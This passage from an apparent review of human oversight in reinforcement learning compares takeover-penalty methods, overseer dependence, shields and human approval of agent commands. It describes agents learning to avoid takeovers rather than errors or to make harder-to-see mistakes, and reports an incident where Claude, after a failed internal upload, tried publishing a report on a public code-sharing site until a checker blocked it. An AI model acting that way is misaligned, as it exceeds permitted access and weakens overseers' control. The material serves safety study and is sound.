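Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, use both signals and spread the penalty over several steps. The reward for a step that came i steps before the last one is

r′ = r − λρⁱ

where λ is the weight of the penalty and ρ, which is at most 1, sets how fast it fades. Earlier steps get a smaller penalty because they are less likely to have caused the takeover. The table compares the penalties for a weight and decay of 0.5 with those from the settings in the experiments:

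| Step | λ = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 | λ = 0.05, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Last before the takeover | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Second to last | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Third to last | 0.125 | 0.018 |
| Total | 0.875 | 0.098 |

Only the first two takeovers in each episode bring a penalty, so the total penalty per episode is at most 0.196, far less than the reward of 10 for success.

The robot acts seven times a second, so three steps cover 0.43 seconds. This may be too short, given how inconsistent the operators were in the video test by Zhang and colleagues. With a delay of 3.3 seconds, for example, the mistake would be 23 steps back, and the penalty would miss it.

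Res-HIL uses the person's actions to correct an existing policy. The robot starts with a fixed policy that imitates 20 demonstrations. A second policy learns a correction, which the robot adds to the fixed policy's action. If the fixed policy proposes to move 5 millimetres to the right and the person moves 2 millimetres to the left, the second policy learns to add 7 millimetres to the left in that situation. The correction starts at zero, so the robot initially performs as well as the imitation policy.

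The researchers compared Res-HIL with HIL-SERL on five tasks:

| Task | HIL-SERL after 10 minutes | Res-HIL after 10 minutes | HIL-SERL at the end | Res-HIL at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, easy | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg in hole, hard | 30% | 64% | 94% | 96% |
| Inserting a vent lid | 10% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| Routing a cable, two cameras | 0% | 66% | 0% | 88% |
| Routing a cable, three cameras | 0% | 92% | 0% | 100% |

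Training ended after 20 minutes for the easy peg task and 45 minutes for the others. HIL-SERL normally needs an hour or more, so its failure with the cable may be partly due to the short training time. Res-HIL also had the advantage of an imitation policy that already succeeded in 46% and 70% of the cable trials.

A further test on the easy peg task separated the effects of the two signals. The full system reached 100% success in eight minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. Without the part of training that copies the person's actions, it reached only 20%. In this task, copying the person's actions contributed more to success than the penalty did, but the penalty saved a lot of time. The test doesn't show how the system would do without any data from the person's actions, because they remained in the stored experience even when it wasn't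 trained to copy them.

### When people step in, and how well they correct

RLIF assumes that people react to bad actions, and copying assumes that their corrections are good. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested both assumptions. Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. This produced about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them under human control.

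The researchers judged each action with a value function from a fully trained robot. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, but its recent progress differed. Participants tended to step in after the estimated value had stopped rising or had fallen for several steps, and seldom because of a single bad action.

This is only a tendency. In data it had not seen, a model based on recent progress flagged 61% of the steps with a takeover, but only 17.5% of the steps it flagged had one. A model based on bad actions, like the one in the RLIF simulations, did worse on both measures, with 45% and 11%.

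The corrections were often poor. The participant's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so at worst it was little better than chance. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot was further from success at the end than at the start. On average, an action during a takeover implied a path to the goal 3.16 times as long as the shortest one, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations of the whole task. Takeovers may be harder because they start after the robot has already gone wrong.

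These figures depend on a learned value function, which may underrate strategies absent from its training data. For example, a participant might grasp an object from the left when the trained robot always grasps it from the right. The researchers found that people often corrected the robot towards a different solution than the one it eventually learned. Copying such corrections closely could keep the robot from settling on either of two good strategies.

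### Learning from imperfect takeovers

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL to treat a correction as a suggestion worth exploring. It adds a bonus to the reward for each step the person controls, rather than a penalty before the takeover. The danger is that the robot will make mistakes to get the bonus.

Suppose the agent in the corridor turns left from M, and the person then takes over in L and moves it right, with a bonus of 0.5. With ordinary Q-learning, Q(L,right) becomes 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, and Q(M,left) becomes 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26. Turning back now has a higher estimated value than going to the goal, as it did with the designed bonus for moving right.

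Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward. The optimistic critic includes the bonus for the current step but takes the value of the next state from the task critic. In the example, the optimistic critic still assigns 1.4 to moving right from L, but only 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to turning left from M. The agent therefore learns to follow the person's correction without learning to provoke it. The policy also copies the person's actions to a small extent. As takeovers become rarer, they make up less of the stored experience, and the bonus loses influence.

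In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. Without the second critic, success fell as the bonus grew. Four people supervised the training of six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL did best. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL had a 10% to 50% higher success rate than the other methods and needed almost 30% less human effort, though only one person supervised these runs.

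Q-OIL also improved a large pretrained model that controlled two robot arms. After training, the model put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts. The same method without the bonus never succeeded, although the person controlled the robot for 25.2% of its training, compared with 18.1% for Q-OIL.

GAINS, the system that Zhang and colleagues built after their video test, addresses inconsistent timing in the operator's takeovers. It gives +10 for success and −1 for the last step before a takeover. If the operator steps in after an action only some of the time, that action can lead to quite different returns. An ordinary Q-value averages these returns. GAINS instead estimates the whole range of likely returns and, during training, chooses actions by the lower part of that range.

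Suppose one action gives a return of 10 in six cases out of ten and −1 in the other four, while another always gives 5. The first has the higher average, 5.6. But if the robot considers only the worst seven of the ten cases, the first action averages (4 × −1 + 3 × 10) / 7 ≈ 3.7, so the robot chooses the second.

Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS with people deciding when to step in. In simulated tasks, a program then supplied the corrections, so differences in operators' skill could not affect the results. GAINS had a 22% higher success rate than RLIF. When the researchers disturbed the robot after training, it recovered in 80.3% of trials, 43% better than HIL-SERL. A real robot trained with GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug with over 90% success in 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly with the plug, probably because the operator could not see the socket well and stepped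 in late or at the wrong moment.

*OHP-RL* deals with corrections that point in roughly the right direction but are not the best action. The preference for the person's action over the rejected one has a weight, or gate, that depends on the situation. For situations with a takeover, training moves the gate towards

β = σ( Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, policy's current action) )

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the two actions are equally good, β is 0.5. It rises if the person's action is better, and it falls once the robot has found something better itself. Success earns a reward of 1, so the two Q-values should differ by at most about 1, and β should stay between about 0.27 and 0.73. The person's preference therefore weakens but does not disappear. In situations without a takeover, training moves the gate towards 0.

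The robot trained with OHP-RL pressed a bell from above in 100% of trials, pushed a ball to its target in 70%, and moved a sandbag in 68%. HIL-SERL reached 98%, 36% and 16% on the same tasks. Another method, SILRI, did almost as well as OHP-RL on the sandbag task, with 66%. The researchers then had the operator give cruder corrections, moving the arm only to a safe area instead of back towards the task. Success fell to 52% with OHP-RL and much further, to 30%, with SILRI, which partly imitates the corrections.

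### Handing the takeovers to a program

All these methods need someone to watch the robot. *UniIntervene*, from June 2026, gives most of that work to a learned model. The model estimates how close the robot is to success and compares its recent progress with an expected rate. Brief drops are normal, for instance when the robot adjusts its grip, so the model intervenes only if progress stays too slow for several steps. It then searches its records of past takeovers for a similar situation, finds a good state that the robot reached afterwards, and steers the robot towards a state like it.

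The researchers added this model to HIL-SERL and trained a robot arm on five tasks. The share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and average success rose from 81% to 88%. The rise in success is less certain than the drop in human control. With 20 test episodes per task, it amounts to seven more successes in 100 trials, which could easily be chance.

The model learns before the robot's training starts and then stays fixed, so it cannot adapt as the robot improves. Its successor from October 2026, *UniIntervene++*, learns during training. At regular points, a scheduler gives control to one of three options: the robot's own policy, a controller that returns the arm to the path of a successful demonstration, or a program that combines ready-made movements for the task. The scheduler receives the task reward, minus a penalty each time it calls for help and a further penalty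 that grows the longer an option runs.

A scheduler like this could keep using the help after the robot no longer needs it. The system therefore regularly makes the robot work alone for a while and measures its progress against the demonstration. If the robot passes several of these tests in a row, the system lengthens the periods without help.

On a slightly different set of five tasks, people controlled the robot for 0.77% of steps, versus 18.84% with UniIntervene and 54.03% with HIL-SERL. The average success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for each of the other two methods. But some of the human work has moved earlier, because someone has to prepare the ready-made movements for each task.

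### Avoiding the takeover instead of the error

An agent that loses reward for each takeover learns to avoid takeovers, which is not always the same as avoiding errors. It could do something harmless but useless, or make mistakes that the person tends to overlook. The systems differ in how far they give the robot a reason to do this:

| System | Effect of a takeover on the robot's reward | What rewards the task itself |
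|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | None | Reward for success |
| RLIF | −1 for the last step before it | Nothing |
| Res-HIL | At most −0.098, and only for the first two | +10 for success, −2 for failure |
| GAINS | −1 for the last step before it | +10 for success |
| Q-OIL | Bonus for each step the person controls | Reward for success, with a separate critic |
| OHP-RL | None | +1 for success |
| UniIntervene++ | None, but the scheduler pays for automated help | Reward for success |

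RLIF is the most vulnerable to a robot that avoids takeovers without doing the task, because avoiding takeovers is all the robot is rewarded for. It relies on the person to step in when the robot does nothing useful. Participants in the Q-OIL study stepped in mainly when progress stalled, so a robot that tried to avoid takeovers by waiting or going back and forth would probably have caused more of them. The study is less reassuring about mistakes that look like progress, since people who step in mainly when progress stalls might not correct them.

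In Res-HIL, the penalty is too small to make giving up worthwhile. Res-HIL uses a discount factor of 0.97, so a success 60 steps away, about the length of the cable task, is worth 10 × 0.97⁶⁰ = 1.6, eight times the largest total penalty for takeovers. The penalty mainly affects how the robot learns to do the task.

GAINS has a larger penalty, and its cautious choice of actions gives bad outcomes more weight. Too much caution can keep a robot from completing its task. In one test of GAINS, Zhang and colleagues changed the training so that large errors in the estimated return had less influence, and the robot learned more slowly from its successes. It broke fewer safety rules, but its success rate fell by 30.7%.

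Leaving out the penalty also has a drawback. If a HIL-SERL operator rescues the robot every time it makes a certain mistake, the mistake's Q-value may stay too high. Long takeovers may have the same effect. Short corrections reduce this problem because the robot then has to finish the task itself, so the rewards it receives reflect the mistake's consequences.

None of these robots had anything like the button in the Off-Switch task, so they could prevent a takeover only by behaving differently. Even so, when takeovers carry a penalty, a falling takeover rate is weak evidence that a robot has learned its task. The robot may have improved, it may have learned to make mistakes that are harder to see, or the person may be tired. Tests in which the robot works alone, like the 100 trials per task for HIL-SERL, can distinguish improvement from the other two explanations.

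## What each channel can do once learning has stopped

A person can still block or replace the actions of an agent that has stopped learning, but changing its reward has no effect, because reward changes an agent only through learning updates. If a trainer gives such an agent −100 for jumping into a pit, it will jump again on its next visit. The developers could save the penalty and train the agent on it later, but the agent would then be learning again.

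Changing the action works on any policy, however bad, but only while a person or a program is there to do it. A reward given during learning still affects the agent's behavior when nobody is present, because its effect is already in the Q-values.

### The corridor agents after the trainer leaves

Suppose several agents have trained in the corridor under different rules, and each has tried every action in M that its trainer allowed. The trainer then leaves. The agents stop learning and always take the action with the highest Q-value.

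| Training | Q(M,right) | Q(M,left) | Q(M,down) | What the agent does in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person replaces down with right, agent records right, values start at 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | Goes right |
| The same, but values start at 2 | 1 | 1.62 | 2 | Falls into the pit |
| Person replaces down with right, agent records down | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | Goes right or falls, with equal chance |
| The same, with a penalty of 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.5 | Goes right |
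| Person blocks down, with a penalty of −10 | 1 | 0.81 | −9.1 | Goes right |
| Bonus of 0.5 for moving from L to M | 1 | 2.37 | −10 | Turns left |
| Extra reward from potentials | 0.5 | 0.31 | −10.5 | Goes right |

The agents in the first two rows had the same trainer and the same rule, and by the end of training both reached the goal in two steps, for a return of 0.9. The agent that started at 0 still does so without the person. The one that started at 2 was proposing down on every visit, and the person was replacing that action each time, so its return is now 0.9 × (−10) = −9. The rewards and executed actions from late in training would look the same for both agents, so telling them apart would require a record of the proposed actions.

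Starting at 0 is not always safe either. In mountain car, 0 is an optimistic value, so starting there could do the same harm as starting at 2 does here.

The agent trained with the bonus keeps walking between L and M after the bonus is removed. If it resumes learning without the bonus and with a step size of 1, each round trip multiplies Q(M,left) by 0.81. After five trips the value is below 1, and the agent goes to the goal. A person could get it there immediately by replacing the action left with right, but would have to do so in every episode.

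### Testing a policy with and without its overseer

Larger agents can also come to depend on an overseer. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. In many of the runs, a program replaced dangerous actions, such as ones that would make the spacecraft approach too fast. The researchers then tested each finished policy 100 times with the program and 100 times without it. These are the average success rates for one learning algorithm and one type of overseer:

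| Task | Penalty when the overseer steps in? | With overseer | Without overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents trained under identical rules also differed, so whether an agent became dependent was partly a matter of chance. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. It may have been too small in the docking tasks, where it was 0.001 per step and the reward for docking was 1. Hamilton and colleagues did not test larger penalties.

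Agents that trained without an overseer, but with a penalty for breaking safety rules, were consistently among the best when working alone. They had to break the rules to learn from the penalty, and that may be acceptable in a simulator but not with a real spacecraft.

If the overseer has to leave eventually, engineers can withdraw it gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the safeguard with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent begins to experience penalties for unsafe actions while it is still learning. In the corridor, the agent that started at 2 would fall the first time the safeguard was not applied. With a step size of 1, that single fall would lower Q(M,down) to −10, which is enough to correct the error.

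Adding an overseer to a finished policy can cause the opposite problem. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots for a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of the field. A robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Four of the training methods used only penalties, early endings or limits on violations. In simulation, the researchers then added a filter that corrected unsafe actions. The share of games without a violation rose by 3 to 22 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7.4 points.

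In a version with one attacker and one defender, the filter lowered the win rates of three of the four methods by 10 to 22 percentage points. The robots had not learned to work with the filter and kept proposing actions that it had to correct. Robots that trained with the filter from the start won the first game 76.5% of the time, compared with at most 56% for the others. Those trained with the filter still broke a safety rule in 10% of games, because the filter was a learned approximation.

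### Shields: overseers computed from a specification

A program can keep overseeing an agent long after a person would have left. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute such a program, called a shield, from a safety specification and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. The specification defines what must never happen, in a formal language for statements about time. The model does not need probabilities or rewards.

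The computation treats safety as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows. It finds all the states from which the shield can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows an action only if every possible next state is one of these.

In one example, the agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank.

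A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice. A shield that acts afterward works on a fixed policy, and the agent doesn't need to know about it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that this kind of shield must stay on after training, whether the agent was penalized for unsafe proposals or received the reward from the safe replacement. A penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, and the reward from the replacement gives the agent no reason to avoid them.

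The shield guarantees that the agent never violates the specification, during or after learning, as long as the real environment behaves as the model allows. Within the model, the shield also blocks only the actions it has to. But if water could flow in faster than the model allows, at 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102.

The original shields block any action that might eventually lead to a violation, however small the chance. Suppose the corridor's floor is slippery, so that moving right from M ends in the pit once in 1,000 attempts. The shield would block right as well as down, and the agent could only walk back and forth. Researchers have therefore designed shields that allow a limited risk.

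*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such shield can guarantee the limit without interfering with some safe policies. Suppose an agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, and each room has an action that always causes an accident. The limit on the probability of an accident is 50%, so a policy can take the dangerous action in one room but not in both. When the agent chooses the dangerous action in one room, the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in the other, so it must either block some safe policies or allow an unsafe one.

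Engineers often don't know the probabilities either. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a range for each one from samples and build the shield for the worst case in that range. If 100 simulated moves right from M produce no slips, the best single estimate of the risk is 0, but the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is 3.6%. With an accident limit of 1%, the shield would let the agent go right every time only after 368 samples without a slip.

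These shields guarantee, with a chosen level of confidence, that the probability of a violation stays below the limit both during and after learning. In the experiments, they met their limits, while shields based on single estimates often failed when there were few samples. The tradeoff was lower reward, and in one game a small sample was not enough to build a shield. Each safety test used only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements.

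### People who approve a deployed agent's actions

Software agents often ask their users to approve or reject a command before running it, because nobody has a complete model of what a computer command might do. Rejecting a command is blocking at exploitation time. The agent's policy normally stays fixed during the session, but the agent can read the rejection and try something else.

The main difficulty is that people stop paying attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they seem to examine plans more closely than single commands.

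Most of the approved commands are probably harmless, so the company also tested how often people catch a dangerous one. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding human review would have helped little.

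The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the checker, which it made the default for many users in August 2026. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

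People did better in a shorter test where unwanted actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

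The group with rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that reviewed everything. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, users had personally approved 133. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time overall once Yan included the time spent setting them.

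Some requests also give the user too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent was running with automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

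Rejecting one action also leaves the agent free to look for another way to get the same result. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic checker blocked the attempt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that tools let users rule out a whole approach, such as anything that requires their password, as well as a single action.

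*Let the Agent Do It?* also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than trust. If developers later use these approvals as rewards, they would be training the next policy to repeat actions that nobody had really examined.

### What the two channels cost

People who change an agent's actions have to work for as long as it operates, while people who change its reward do most of their work before release. Suppose a trainer spends 40 hours teaching a robot by reward, and 100 copies of it then work 2,000 hours each. The training comes to less than one second per hour of operation. If each robot needs its own overseer, the overseers will work 200,000 hours in total.

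A stand-in also moves much of the overseer's work to before release. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) report in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that shields have not been widely used because they require expertise in formal methods and a lot of engineering to build the model. Their software is meant to reduce that work. For a learned classifier like the Atari Blocker, someone has to label enough examples to train it. Abel and colleagues suggest that the person can stop watching once the classifier passes a test on examples it has not seen. An agent that is still learning may later reach situations the test did not cover. Once the policy is fixed, learning can no longer lead the agent to those situations, but a change in its environment still could.

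Reaction time matters only for an overseer. Abel and colleagues point out that a car can brake just before an obstacle only if it is moving slowly. If a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the overseer takes one second to react, the car needs about 3.6 metres to stop from 3 metres per second and 86 metres from 30. A shield can calculate when to act if its model includes the car's momentum, and a policy that has learned to slow down in time needs no intervention.

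Mistakes in the reward can also last longer than mistakes in overseeing actions. An overseer who misses a dangerous action allows one accident but may catch the next dangerous action. If a mistake in the reward becomes part of the policy, every copy of the agent will repeat it until the developers retrain the agent.

Using both channels can reduce accidents further, because an accident requires a dangerous proposal and a missed intervention:

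accidents per visit = share of visits with a dangerous proposal × share of those proposals that the overseer misses

The corridor agent that started at 2 proposes down on every visit. An overseer who misses 1% of these proposals lets it fall about once in 100 visits, while one who misses 86.4%, as Anthropic's testers did, lets it fall about 86 times. An agent with accurate values that still explores one time in ten proposes down on one visit in 30, so with the second overseer it would fall about three times in 100 visits.

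| Channel | When | Effect | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the action | Learning time | Prevents the action at once; what the agent learns depends on the action it records and any penalty | Constant attention; the agent may come to depend on the overseer |
| Changing the action | Exploitation time | Prevents the action while a person or program is present; the policy stays the same | Work for every hour of operation, late reactions and missed dangers |
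| Changing the reward | Learning time | Cannot prevent the current action, but changes how likely the agent is to repeat it | Accidents during learning; a badly chosen reward teaches the wrong behaviour |
| Changing the reward | Exploitation time | No effect on a fixed policy; earlier rewards still influence behaviour through what the agent learned | Every copy repeats the same mistakes until someone trains it again |
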